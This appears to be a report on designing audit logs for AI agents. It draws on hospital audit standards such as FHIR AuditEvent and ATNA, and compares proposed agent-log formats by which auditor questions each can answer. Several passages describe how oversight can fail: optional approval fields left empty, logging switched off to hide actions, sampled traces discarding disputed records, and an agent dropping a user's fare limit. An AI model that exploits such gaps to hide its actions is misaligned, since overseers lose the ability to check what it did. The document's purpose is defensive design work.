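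Sharing a vocabulary may not be enough for two systems to interpret each other's records. *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange Format* (Januário, 2026) compared the LOINC codes that Hungary and Portugal use for diabetes. Hungary had 57 and Portugal had 26, but only 14 were the same. A Portuguese system that recognised only its own list would therefore recognise about a quarter of the Hungarian codes. The two countries code at different levels of detail, which LOINC makes easy because it has, for instance, separate codes for glucose in blood and glucose in serum. The comparison covers one disease in two countries, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

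Januário also surveyed health organisations about the planned European format and received 30 usable responses. Only 46% of the fields in patient summaries and 28% of those in hospital discharge reports were available as structured data. Between 13% and 26% of the fields that respondents rated very important did not exist in their systems.

An empty medication list may mean that the patient takes nothing or that nobody asked. The R6 draft now lets a system record explicitly that a patient has no known medications. An agent log needs the same distinction between "nobody approved this" and "this system does not record approvals".

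### openEHR's separate definitions

openEHR, a rival approach with European and Australian roots, models clinical content separately from the software that stores it. The software works with a very general reference model. Clinicians then describe each kind of content in its own definition, an "archetype", so that a new kind of content shouldn't require a new database. openEHR's *Action Archetype* for procedures covers planning, scheduling, performance, suspension, cancellation and completion. With that definition, a cancelled operation still has a place in the record.

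The two camps tried and failed to agree. Freriks, whose European group copied openEHR's archetype model into its own standard, recalls that HL7 expected the Europeans to assimilate. Jaffe and colleagues, on HL7's side, are more diplomatic but also report that efforts to define a single global reference model failed. Even a joint standard for basic data types, such as dates and quantities, took until 2009, after more than five years of unsuccessful work.

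More recently, some organisations have used openEHR to store records and FHIR to exchange them. Black Book Market Research's *Download the Black Book Global Growth Opportunities for openEHR Adoption in 2026–2027* calls this the market norm, but the firm sells reports on openEHR's growth, so it is a weak source for that claim.

### What to copy for agent logs

An agent log schema should have fewer optional fields than HL7 did. Two hospitals can agree on which fields to fill in before they connect their systems, but an auditor reads agent logs after the event, when nobody can fill in what a vendor never recorded. Profiles would help only if every company involved in a task followed the same one, and in a travel booking, the user's agent, the travel agency and the airline could easily follow three different ones.

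HL7's 80% rule needs a different test for agent logs. The rule suits healthcare because clinical systems already record much of what other clinicians need. Debugging logs don't record much of what auditors need, so a core limited to what 80% of agent products record today could exclude approvals. The rule is still useful because it gives a committee a reason to reject proposed fields. For agent logs, the committee could reject any core field whose proposer can't name an auditor's question that it answers.

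Vendors should declare their extensions and mark any that change the meaning of a record. The destructive commands in the Hugging Face intrusion, which ran in a test mode, are a close parallel to the anti-prescription (an instruction that a patient must not take a drug). If a vendor recorded the test mode in an ordinary extension, an auditor's software could skip that extension and report deletions that never happened.

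CDA's success is a reason to keep readable text next to the coded fields, so that software that doesn't recognise a new type of action could at least display it. In an agent log, that text should be the original tool call and its result, with any secrets removed. A summary written by the vendor would be easier to read, but the vendor has an interest in how it sounds.

Finally, vendors should test the schema on working systems before finalizing it, and the tests should cover what records mean as well as their format. Ontario and Alberta might have found their disagreement early if both had run the same merge and compared the results. Agent vendors could run such tests on a refused payment, a booking completed with a substitution and a task that one agent hands to another. The handoff deserves particular attention because most of what an auditor wants to know about an agent concerns a sequence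 of actions. Bender and Sartipi criticized FHIR early on for providing little detail on how to combine resources or represent a workflow, and they expected implementations to diverge there.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Clinical concepts are old and fairly stable. Nurses measure height much as they did in 1987, and the US can plan to use FHIR R4 for more than a decade. HL7 has struggled when a field was still changing. Health Intersections wrote about genetics in 2014 that FHIR had seemed the wrong place to test unsettled ideas, but that enthusiasm for new subjects made it impractical to exclude them. HL7 settled for keeping them well away from the normative content.

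Most types of agent action are as unsettled as genetics was then. A vendor can add a tool in a software update and replace it a few months later, so if the schema's designers waited for five production systems in two countries, as HL7 does for level 5, some definitions would be obsolete before they qualified. The designers could instead freeze a small set of fields, such as the operator, the time, the authority and the outcome, and publish the types of action in a separate list that changes more often. This is close to openEHR's division between a stable model and separate archetypes. Each record would then have to include the version of the list it used, or an auditor in 2029 could not interpret a record from 2026.

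Senders of clinical records and senders of agent logs also have different incentives. A hospital that refers a patient normally wants the next doctor to understand the record, while an airline whose agent sold the wrong ticket may prefer an ambiguous one. HL7's experience with optional fields comes mostly from senders who had no reason to exploit them, so it probably understates the harm such fields could do in an agent log. If the approval field were optional, a vendor could leave it empty whenever its agent had not obtained approval, and its records would still conform to the standard.

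## Hospital audit logs as the nearest precedent

Hospital audit logs are a closer match for agent logs than clinical records are. Audit logs record who opened, changed or deleted a patient's record, and some of those people would prefer to keep their actions hidden. A hospital also runs software from many vendors, so the logs from different systems have to make sense together.

Hospitals depend on these logs because they can't tightly restrict access to patient records. A doctor in an emergency may need a record that nobody expected her to need. *Accountability using ATNA Audit* (2010), by one of the creators of the main hospital logging profile, explains that hospitals give access to anyone who might need it, and rely on professional ethics and later analysis of the log to deal with misuse. An operator takes a similar risk when it gives an agent broad permissions because it can't predict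 which tools a task will need. The risk is greater with an agent because it has no professional licence that it could lose for misusing its access.

### From RFC 3881 to ATNA

The common format began with *Security Audit and Access Accountability Message XML Data Definitions for Healthcare Applications* (Marshall, 2004), which combined the work of HL7 and four other groups. Most people call it RFC 3881, after its number in the Internet Engineering Task Force's document series. It was never an internet standard, and in a note on its first page the Task Force disclaims any knowledge of whether it is fit for use.

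Each record covers who did what, from where, through which system and to whose data. Marshall required only a few fields, including the event, the time in UTC, the outcome, the user's identifier and the system that reported it. The user's role was optional because many security systems couldn't supply it.

Marshall let each hospital choose which events to log and left other standards bodies to define conformance. But he recommended always logging when someone changes which events the system logs, views the log, or edits or deletes its entries. Agent logs need the same rule, since the easiest way to hide an action is to switch off the logging first.

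DICOM, the standard for medical images, then made the format binding for products that claim to follow it. DICOM's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026) warns that nobody maintains RFC 3881 any more and that it has diverged from DICOM's version, although other documents still cite it.

Under DICOM's 2024 edition, a product that reports an activity must use the standard message, but it doesn't have to send a message every time the activity occurs. An auditor who finds no entry for a deletion therefore can't conclude that nobody deleted anything, even if every product in the hospital conforms to the standard.

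Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), an organisation that writes rules for combining existing standards, built a logging system around the message. IHE's *Audit Trail and Node Authentication (ATNA) Profile* requires systems to identify their users, synchronise their clocks and report events to a shared repository. If a system can't reach the repository, IHE's *Record Audit Event [ITI-20]* requires it to store the record and send it later. That works only if the system detects the failure. ATNA also lets products use UDP, a network protocol that doesn't confirm delivery, so a record can be lost without the sender detecting it.

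ATNA is meant for surveillance, which means learning what normal activity looks like and spotting departures from it. IHE expects each product to keep a separate, more detailed log for forensic work, possibly in its own format. A similar division could suit agents, with a minimal shared log to establish whose agent acted and detailed transcripts to explain why.

### One AuditEvent, field by field

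FHIR's version of the audit message is a resource called AuditEvent. The example below records a doctor opening a patient's blood glucose result. It follows the draft for release R6, but the people are invented, and it uses plain text where a real record would mostly use codes.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AuditEvent",
  "type": { "text": "RESTful Operation" },
  "subtype": [{ "text": "read" }],
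  "action": "R",
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z",
  "recorded": "2026-11-03T09:14:08Z",
  "outcome": { "code": { "code": "success" } },
  "authorization": [{ "text": "treatment" }],
  "patient": { "display": "Anna Weber" },
  "agent": [
    { "who": { "display": "Dr Ruth Okafor" },
      "requestor": true,
      "location": { "display": "Ward 3" } },
    { "who": { "display": "Ward tablet 12" },
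      "requestor": false,
      "networkString": "ward3-tablet12" }
  ],
  "source": { "observer": { "display": "Records server" } },
  "entity": [{ "what": { "reference": "Observation/glucose-0417" } }]
}
```

In FHIR an "agent" is any participant in the event, such as a person, an organisation, a device or a program. Here the doctor and her tablet are both agents.

| Question | Fields | In this record | What the draft requires |
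|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | `agent` | The doctor, who started the event, and her tablet | At least one participant |
| What? | `type`, `subtype`, `action`, `patient`, `entity` | A read of one result belonging to Anna Weber | Only `type` |
| When? | `occurredDateTime`, `recorded` | The read, and the log entry a second later | Only `recorded` |
| Where? | `location`, `networkString`, `source` | Ward 3, the tablet's network name, and the server that made the entry | Only the reporting system |
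| Why? | `authorization` | Treatment | Nothing |
| With what outcome? | `outcome` | Success | Nothing |

A conforming record can therefore omit the patient, the data and the outcome. Marshall's older format required the outcome.

The outcome field also hides partial success. Marshall reasoned that an interrupted transfer of a scan could count as a success, because the person responsible was the same either way, and HL7's *AuditEvent definitions* repeats his wording. That rule makes sense for finding out who looked at a scan, but it would be a bad one for the flight example, where the dispute is about a booking that succeeded with the wrong ticket. DICOM handles mixed results better by requiring one message for the part that succeeded and another for the part that failed.

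The `action` field has only five values, for create, read, update, delete and execute. Marshall treated anything outside the first four as an execute, so an agent's payments, emails and handoffs to other agents could all get the same code. The codes are also open to interpretation. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* classes a search as an execute, but an example from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform codes one as a read. Marshall's definition of "read" included queries, which gives the Uzbek choice some support. An auditor who counted reads across both kinds of log would get an inconsistent total, with searches included from only one of them.

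The field names have also changed. The `type` field in R4 became `category` in R5, and the R6 draft changes it back to `type`. Software that looks for only one of the names will miss records from some releases.

When a doctor runs a search, the log should contain the query but not the results, because HL7 wants to avoid copying sensitive data that anyone with the right permissions could retrieve by repeating the search. But an agent often reads web pages that its operator doesn't control and that may change within an hour, so repeating its search may not show an auditor what the agent read.

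HL7 expects both the program that requests data and the server that supplies it to log the event, so a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a problem. eHealth Suisse's *Audit logs* describes this arrangement in the Swiss national record, where the client and the community that holds the data each write a log, and the two can be compared. To help match the records, IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* recommends copying the request's identifier into both.

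### What Provenance adds

Provenance is a separate FHIR resource that records how data reached its current state. An AuditEvent usually comes from the system that responds to a request, while Provenance comes from the application that creates or changes the data.

When Dr Okafor views the glucose result, her access produces an AuditEvent but no Provenance, because she changed nothing. If she then writes a diagnosis based on the result, the server logs the new entry in an AuditEvent, and her application can attach a Provenance record that names her as the author and the glucose result as a source. If the server rejects the diagnosis, only the AuditEvent remains.

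Agent logs need to record both actions and provenance. An action log could show that an agent used the stolen Hugging Face credentials, but tracing where it got them would require provenance information.

### What the law asks for

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, requires organisations to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data (45 CFR 164.312(b)). The rule doesn't specify events, fields or a format such as RFC 3881 or DICOM, so a hospital can comply even if its systems produce incompatible logs.

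Swiss law is more specific. The regulations for the national patient record require ATNA audit events, according to CARA's *Record Audit Event [ITI-20]*, the documentation of a Swiss medication service. The EU AI Act's logging rule is closer to the American approach.

### Using security logs to measure work

IHE chose ATNA's events for privacy and security, and cautions that they are not meant for measuring staff performance. Researchers still use audit logs, usually the EHR vendor's own, to measure clinicians' work, because the logs already exist and cover everyone. In *Tethered to the EHR* (2017), Arndt, Beasley and colleagues analysed three years of logs from 142 family doctors in Wisconsin. They calculated that the doctors spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the EHR, and checked their measurements by watching doctors work.

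*Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reviewed 85 studies and found that only 19 had validated their results in any way, 9 of them by direct observation. The studies also differed in how they grouped logged actions into activities such as "chart review" and how they treated repeated actions and gaps.

A log usually records moments, so researchers have to infer how much of the time between them was work. Suppose a doctor opens a note at 9:00 and signs it at 9:04, with nothing logged in between. A study that counts any gap under five minutes as work would record four minutes, while one that stops counting after one minute would record one. The log doesn't show whether she was reading the note or talking to the patient.

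The problem persisted as the field grew. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, found 102 further articles, of which eight reported validation. Forty used only measures that EHR vendors had calculated, which saves effort but makes researchers depend on the vendors' definitions. Definitions varied widely even for a measure as simple as time spent outside scheduled hours.

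In *Characterizing physician EHR use with vendor derived data* (2021), Melnick, Ong and colleagues tested seven proposed standard measures for 573 doctors at two US health systems with different EHR vendors. They could calculate only five. The study covered just one month at two organisations, but it shows that agreeing on a measure doesn't ensure that the logs contain the data needed to calculate it.

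Agent logs would have the same problem if someone used them to count errors or compare vendors. But they should be easier to validate, because a tester can run an agent in a closed environment that captures every action and then compare that capture with the agent's log, which is much harder to do with a doctor.

### The report patients never got

US patients can ask for a list of some disclosures of their data. The list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the organisation's own operations, which make up most disclosures. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, required the Department of Health and Human Services to add those made through an electronic health record.

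In May 2011 the department proposed something broader, an "access report" that would list everyone who had opened a patient's electronic records over the previous three years, including the organisation's own staff. Each entry would give the date, time and person's name, and describe the data and the action if available. The department thought this was reasonable because HIPAA's audit rule already required organisations to record such activity.

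Hospitals, insurers and doctors' practices objected, as did the American Hospital Association and the Medical Group Management Association. They argued that the necessary entries sat in many separate systems and that merging them would be expensive. They also said that few patients asked for the existing lists and that the new report could be very long and hard to understand. They worried that naming employees would expose them to harassment.

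In December 2013 a federal advisory committee on health IT advised against going ahead with the proposal. It recommended starting with disclosures outside the organisation and trying the technology in pilots first. Five years later the department announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

The objectors would have had to pay for the reports, so their cost estimates deserve some suspicion. But their technical complaint was credible. ATNA had a standard way to send audit records to a repository but none to retrieve them, as IHE's *Add RESTful Query and Feed to ATNA* acknowledges. The supplement that added one uses FHIR, which was only a first draft in 2011. The department had assumed that anyone required to keep logs could produce a readable report from them.

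Anyone who wants agent logs to serve customers and bystanders should therefore design the report those people will see together with the record. For agents, the complaint about employees' names is fairly simple to resolve by naming the responsible organisation instead.

### Recording AI in health data

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial-use guide whose text is still changing, covers AI that produces or changes health data, but not an agent that only reads a patient's record. It requires a label on any resource that AI has influenced, even if AI changed only one field. An optional Provenance record can add the AI system's name and version, the prompt, the data the system received and any human reviewer.

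The label became compulsory during drafting. An earlier version let implementers use Provenance alone, so readers had to search for a Provenance record for every item. The current text forbids readers from treating a missing Provenance record as evidence that AI wasn't involved. A shared schema for agents could do the same, with one compulsory marker and optional detail. HL7's label still depends on honest reporting, because HL7 treats it as a declaration by the system that produced the data and doesn't define how to detect undeclared AI.

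HL7 has narrowed the guide's coverage of agents. The earlier ballot text included messages between agents, tool calls and guardrails (automatic checks on what an AI system produces) among the things an implementer might record. HL7 described such workflows as complex to capture and suggested attaching a process diagram. By August, an HL7 page stated that the guide doesn't address chains of AI models and generally doesn't address guardrails.

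The reason came up in a meeting that month, which Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) summarises. A developer described a voice agent that fills in a questionnaire during a phone call. Gino Canessa of Microsoft replied that transcribing the call, extracting the data and filling in the form would each need a separate Provenance record. John Moehrke, a co-chair of HL7's security group, accepted that the guide had no instructions for this.

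One developer at the meeting, Malte Sussdorff, had already worked around the problem. His software, which about ten doctors use in two German practices, saves the transcript as a separate item with its own Provenance before passing it to the next model. An auditor can then tell a transcription error from an extraction error. The deployment is small and follows a fixed sequence of steps, and an agent that chooses its own steps would produce many more intermediate items.

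HL7 also has codes for why an AI system is using data. *Controlling AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes separate codes for training a model, supporting a treatment decision and supporting a payment decision. A patient could allow use for treatment decisions but refuse it for payment decisions, and an AuditEvent has a field that could record the code. An agent schema could use similar codes to distinguish, for example, comparing fares from buying a ticket.

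IHE's basic audit patterns don't include one for AI agents. A US government page, *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, describes identity, authorization and delegation for agents as still evolving.

### What agent logs can reuse

The hospital standards come close to some of what an agent log needs, but they stop short in important places.

| What the auditor needs | Nearest place in the hospital standards | What is still missing |
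|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | A list of participants and the policies that authorised them | Who delegated to whom, and with what limits |
| Model version | A link from the participant to a device record, which can include a version | A duty to record the version and configuration for every action |
| Refused action | A failed outcome, or a record that an authorization service denied access | Standard codes for whether the model, the surrounding software or a person refused |
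| Planned action | A link from an event to the proposal or order behind it | A log entry for a plan that nobody carried out |

Delegation is the hardest gap to fill with existing fields. When a program uses an access token, a digital pass that lets it act for someone, IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2025) provides for one client program and at most one user, which fits a doctor using an app. In the flight example, a developer could list all three agents as participants, but the list wouldn't show their order or where the fare limit disappeared. HL7 has the beginnings of a solution in FHIR's Provenance, which can record whom a participant acted on behalf of, but only for data that someone created or changed.

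Hospital audit standards cover refusals better. HL7 includes access-control decisions among the events worth logging, and IHE has a pattern for decisions based on a patient's consent, in which "failure" means that the service denied access. Neither covers a model that declines a task by itself, because no access-control service is involved.

Outside health care, it would probably be a mistake to write an agent schema as a profile of AuditEvent, even though developers could then reuse existing software. The profile would inherit fields for patients and hospital visits, five action codes that barely distinguish one tool call from another, and a dependence on HL7's release schedule. Designers would do better to copy the basic structure of participants, action, object, time, purpose and outcome, and make more of it compulsory. They should also reverse DICOM's rule on when to report, so that a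 product conforms only if it logs every action the schema covers.

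## The formats now proposed for agent logs

Several groups have already written formats for recording what AI agents do, so a designer doesn't have to build one from hospital standards. Some are for monitoring and others are for evidence, which explains most of the gaps in each.

### OpenTelemetry's AI conventions

In OpenTelemetry, the record of one step is called a span. A span has a name, start and end times, and a list of named values called attributes. The project also publishes conventions for the attributes' names and meanings, including a set for generative AI that covers calls to models, tools and agents.

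In the flight example, the user's agent calls the travel agency's agent. The span below records that call in the format described in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Its values are invented, and it leaves out the times and identifiers that every span has.

```
name:                    invoke_agent Fare Finder
kind:                    CLIENT
gen_ai.operation.name:   invoke_agent
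gen_ai.provider.name:    vendor_b
gen_ai.agent.name:       Fare Finder
gen_ai.conversation.id:  conv_7781
server.address:          agents.agency.example
```

`CLIENT` marks a call to an agent that runs elsewhere. OpenTelemetry requires only two attributes in every case, the operation and the provider. It also requires the error type if the call failed, and the agent's name, conversation identifier and requested model if the software has them. It recommends recording the model that responded, the server's address, settings such as temperature (how random the model's output is) and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

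Four attributes are opt-in: the messages sent to the model, the messages it returned, the system instructions (the operator's general instructions to the model) and the definitions of its tools. If the user's agent gave the agency's agent her fare limit, it did so in a message. By default, the span would therefore record the call to the agency's agent, but not whether her agent asked for the lowest fare.

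Tool call arguments are also opt-in, according to the developer's guide *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026). Holloran gives good reasons for leaving content out by default. Prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring products, and a monitoring vendor probably controls access less tightly than a company controls access to its own database.

Even the required provider name may be wrong. Several hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to models from other companies, so monitoring software can record `openai` for a model that OpenAI didn't make. OpenTelemetry allows this and requires only that the name be based on the best information available to the software.

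OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the project's attributes from before a recent reorganisation. It includes attributes for a quality score and the time until the first piece of a reply arrives, but none for an approval, a refusal or the person the agent was acting for. The project may have added some since.

Developers can still record wrong values in the attributes OpenTelemetry does have. Suppose two identical requests, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic, each contain 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 come from a cache of text that the provider has already processed. Holloran explains that OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens and Anthropic would report 1,000, because Anthropic reports cached tokens separately. OpenTelemetry defines its shared attribute as the total, so a developer who copies Anthropic's number into it produces a correctly formatted record that shows a tenth of the true count.

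### Still in development

These conventions appear to be unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that their repository marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. In December, Holloran found everything in it still marked that way. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported in June that OpenTelemetry had stabilised them, but this appears to be wrong, since OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces only that they now have their own repository. Shah's article also describes the standard using `gen_ai.system`, an attribute that OpenTelemetry had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name` in version 1.37, according to the database vendor Greptime (2026).

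The status matters to an auditor because names can still change, and products don't all change at once. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose software follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old names by default and offer the new ones as an option. One product can therefore record the provider under `gen_ai.system` and another under `gen_ai.provider.name`, and both are following the project's instructions. An auditor's software has to look for both names, as it does with the renamed fields in FHIR's AuditEvent.

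Vendors haven't waited for a stable version. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October that lets developers send OpenTelemetry traces from its models and managed agents to their own monitoring tools. A new schema would have to work alongside traces that many operators already collect.

### The Agent Audit Trail

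*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed for evidence. The document is an individual internet-draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no standing as a standard. The draft of 19 August is the second version and expires on 19 February 2027. A notice on its front page limits citation to "work in progress". Sharif lists its intended status as "Standards Track", which is only what he hopes it will become.

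The record below describes the same call from the user's agent to the agency's agent. The values are invented, and the identifiers and hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "record_id": "f47a...",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-03T09:14:07.120Z",
  "agent_id": "urn:agent:assistant.vendor-a.example",
  "agent_version": "3.2.0",
  "session_id": "a1b2...",
  "action_type": "delegation",
  "action_detail": {
    "delegate_agent_id": "urn:agent:fares.agency.example",
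    "delegate_trust_level": "L1",
    "task_description_hash": "9b1e...",
    "constraints": ["lowest fare"]
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "trust_level": "L1",
  "parent_record_id": "c93d...",
  "prev_hash": "a7ff...",
  "record_phase": "pre_execution"
}
```

All twelve top-level fields are mandatory. `trust_level` shows how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, on a scale from L0 to L4 defined in a separate specification. `prev_hash` contains a digest of the previous record, so that readers can detect later changes to that record. `record_phase` shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action.

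Sharif defines seven types of action: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, escalations to a person or a higher authority, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. This improves on AuditEvent's five codes because delegation has its own type. But a payment, an email and a deleted file are all tool calls, so an auditor can tell them apart only by the name the vendor gave the tool.

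There are five outcome codes: success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. In a record written after an action, "success" means that the action was completed as intended. In a record written before the action, as in the example, it means only that the software allowed the action to go ahead. A program that counted successes without checking `record_phase` could therefore count a ticket that nobody issued. None of the five codes fits a booking that went through with the wrong ticket.

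The format handles refusals much better. A denied action has its own outcome, and the record can include one or more of nine reason codes, such as a missing permission, a revoked identity or a match on a sanctions list. The standard reasons all describe checks by the surrounding software, so a vendor would have to invent its own codes for cases where a customer says no or the model declines the task.

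The format handles content more strictly than OpenTelemetry does. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and replaces them with hashes, which are short digests calculated from the text. Someone who has the original text can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed, but the hash doesn't contain the text. If the agency kept the message it received, an auditor could hash that message and compare the result with `task_description_hash`. A match would show that the agency received exactly what the user's agent sent. If nobody kept the message, the hash would be almost useless. Operators may store the original text in a separate system, but they don't have to.

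Hashes also protect privacy less than they appear to. A tool call's parameters, such as a cabin class, are often short and predictable, so anyone can hash each likely value and see which one matches.

In the example, the auditor can see the fare limit because the user's agent listed it in plain text under `constraints`. That field is optional, and an agent that dropped the limit would probably leave it out of the record too.

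Approvals have no field of their own. An escalation record can show that the agent asked a person, and the optional `human_override` field covers cases where someone intervened in an action or overrode it, but neither was designed to record an ordinary approval, such as a user agreeing to buy a non-refundable ticket. Sanctions screening has its own optional field with four parts, although most agents will never need it and HL7 would probably have made it an extension.

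The draft also contains mistakes. It dates the EU AI Act's logging duty to August 2026, but the duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI system logging, as a standard on lifecycle processes. Its instructions for marking a deleted record use the event `record_deleted`, which is missing from its list of permitted events.

### Transcripts, security events and tool calls

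Verifiable Agent Conversations, another individual internet-draft, which Birkholz co-wrote, is closer to a signed transcript. Its schema covers the user's messages, the model's replies and reasoning, and tool calls with their results. The signature lets a reader check that nobody has altered the record. A transcript from the user's agent would probably settle whether the agent passed on the fare limit, because it would contain the words the agent received and sent. It would also contain everything else in the conversation, so an operator couldn't simply hand it to a passenger whose travel the agent had cancelled.

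The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for security events. It has classes for events such as logins, file changes and requests from one program to another, each with its own fields. OCSF is most useful for the systems that an agent acts on. A security team can convert ordinary machine logs, such as Hugging Face's, to OCSF and search them together. In the general classes, a deletion by an agent looks much like a deletion by a person, so it is easy to search for. But these classes have no fields for which instruction led to the deletion or who approved it. OCSF allows extensions, so a designer could add those fields.

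The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools, so it would be a convenient place to require a record of tool calls. The June 2025 version recommends that the software on the agent's side log tool use for auditing, but it doesn't define what an entry should contain. Tool servers can also send log messages, but their developers decide what those messages contain. Two products can therefore follow MCP and produce entirely different logs, or none at all. OpenTelemetry has partly filled this gap by adding conventions for MCP in version 1.39, as Greptime notes.

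### The Flight Recorder's eight fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* has the schema that most closely matches an auditor's questions. Each event has eight fields. The table shows them for the event in which the airline's agent issues the ticket, with invented values in the last column.

| Field | What it contains | The airline's ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Issue one ticket, business class |
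| Policy evaluation | Each automatic check, its verdict and the version of the policy | Payment check, version 12: allowed |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt they saw | None |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | `TKT_ISSUE`, class J |
| Effects | The response, error or change that followed | Order ZQ4M8T, non-refundable |
| Context provenance | The sources and earlier results that the agent used, and whether it was running in a test or live environment | The agency's message; live |
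| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools | Two hashes |
| Delegation provenance | Who asked, the matching event in their log, and the limits of the authority they gave | The agency's agent; one ticket, any cabin |

The approval field includes the prompt the person saw, and the customer may need that prompt to get out of the contract. The delegation field would also help her, since "any cabin" in the airline's record would be evidence that the agency or her own agent dropped the limit.

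Separating intent from execution lets an auditor see whether the surrounding software changed the model's request. Recording the exact command would also have helped an auditor identify the test-mode commands in the Hugging Face intrusion, if a parameter switched that mode on. The Flight Recorder would have kept that parameter, whereas the Agent Audit Trail would have stored only a hash computed partly from it, so the auditor would have seen the name of a deletion tool and the outcome "success".

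The schema has no field for the model version. A hash of the agent's software doesn't identify a model that runs on another company's servers, because that company can replace the model without changing the agent's software. The paper also deliberately leaves the model's reasoning out of the schema. It argues that reasoning varies between models and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Verifiable Agent Conversations includes reasoning, and the Agent Audit Trail allows a hash of it.

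The evidence that the eight fields help is encouraging but limited. In one simulated incident, a text search of plain logs for automatic policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search on the structured field returned only that match. But *Agent Flight Recorder* tested its own queries on failures it had planted, and compared the results with plain logs rather than an established audit product. The only real agent traces in the evaluation came from five coding tasks with 38 events in total, none of them an approval or a delegation. The two fields that matter most in the flight dispute therefore remain untested on real agents.

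The tests suggest that structured fields add little storage. In the simulated workload, an event took 476 bytes in the new schema and 272 in the plain format, so a million events in the new schema would take less than half a gigabyte.

### Which questions each format answers

The table compares the three formats that help most with the audit questions from the Hugging Face case and the flight. The OpenTelemetry column is based on the attributes from before the move to the new repository.

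| Question | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Agent Audit Trail | Agent Flight Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Agent's name, identifier and version, if available | Agent's identifier and version, always | Identity of the recorder; hash of the agent's software |
| Under whose authority? | No field; opt-in messages may show it | Hash of the delegated task; optional limits; optional human override | Policy checks; approval and the prompt shown; limits of the delegation |
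| With which model version? | Requested model, if available; responding model and settings recommended | Optional model name; hash of the configuration recommended at the start | No field |
| On whose system? | Server's address recommended for remote calls | Optional address of the tool's server | Type of environment, but not its owner |
| What was refused? | Type of error only | "Denied", with optional reason codes | Verdict of each policy check |
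| What followed from what? | Times; trace, span and parent identifiers | Time; previous record; the call that each tool response answers | Order of events; sources used; parent event in another agent's log |

None of the formats requires the operator's name, which every auditor needs. The Agent Audit Trail comes closest, because an agent's identifier may include a company's web domain, as it does in the example. OpenTelemetry probably doesn't require the name because engineers reading their own company's traces already know who the operator is, but leaving it out is harder to justify in formats made for outsiders.

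In the last row, "parent" also means different things in different formats. In OpenTelemetry, a span's parent is the step that led to it. In the Agent Audit Trail, `parent_record_id` always points to the previous record, whether or not one action caused the other. If an agent reads an email, checks the weather and then makes a payment that the email requested, the payment's parent in the Agent Audit Trail is the weather check. Only the Flight Recorder has a field for recording the email as the source of the payment.

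### Why monitoring records make weak evidence

OpenTelemetry allows custom attributes, so someone could add the missing ones. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, recommends traces with records of authorization, approval and policy enforcement. Extra attributes would help, but they wouldn't change how companies collect and store traces.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. OpenTelemetry lists which attributes software should provide at the start of a span so that a sampling program can decide whether to keep it. A tenth of all bookings is plenty for estimating the average response time, so sampling works well for monitoring. But if the airline keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the one in dispute. If all three companies in the flight example independently sample at that rate, the chance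 that all three kept their records of the booking is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Monitoring conventions also combine events that an auditor might want to see separately. Holloran notes that one span should cover a call to a model together with its automatic retries. The span then shows an engineer how long the user waited in total, but an auditor may not learn from it that earlier attempts failed.

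The evidence formats are built on the opposite assumption, that the company holding the log may want to change it. Both the Agent Audit Trail and the Flight Recorder are therefore designed more to expose later edits than to ensure that every action is recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* states that completeness is not a goal. A log can be unaltered and still omit an action that bypassed the recorder.

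A designer would do best to combine parts of several formats. OpenTelemetry's trace and span identifiers are worth keeping because monitoring tools already support them. The Flight Recorder has the best fields for approval and delegation, and the Agent Audit Trail's reason codes are a good starting list for refusals. The audit records should go through a separate channel with no sampling, even when they share identifiers with the monitoring traces. Otherwise an engineer who lowers the sampling rate to cut a storage bill could unknowingly discard audit records.

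## Choosing the fields of a common record

With the audit questions as its starting point, a committee can take every proposed field through four steps.

1. Find a question that needs the field. Remove the field from a sample record and try to answer every audit question again. If nothing becomes harder to answer, leave the field out.
2. Check that most vendors could fill it. Their software needs access to the value, even if it doesn't record the value today.
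3. Fix the values that the field may contain, with a definition and an example of each.
4. Require a reason code whenever the field is empty.

A count of the tokens the model processed fails the first step because no audit question depends on it, though engineers need it to control costs. The user's approval passes the first two steps because the rule on non-refundable tickets depends on it, and the software that shows her a confirmation screen can also record her answer.

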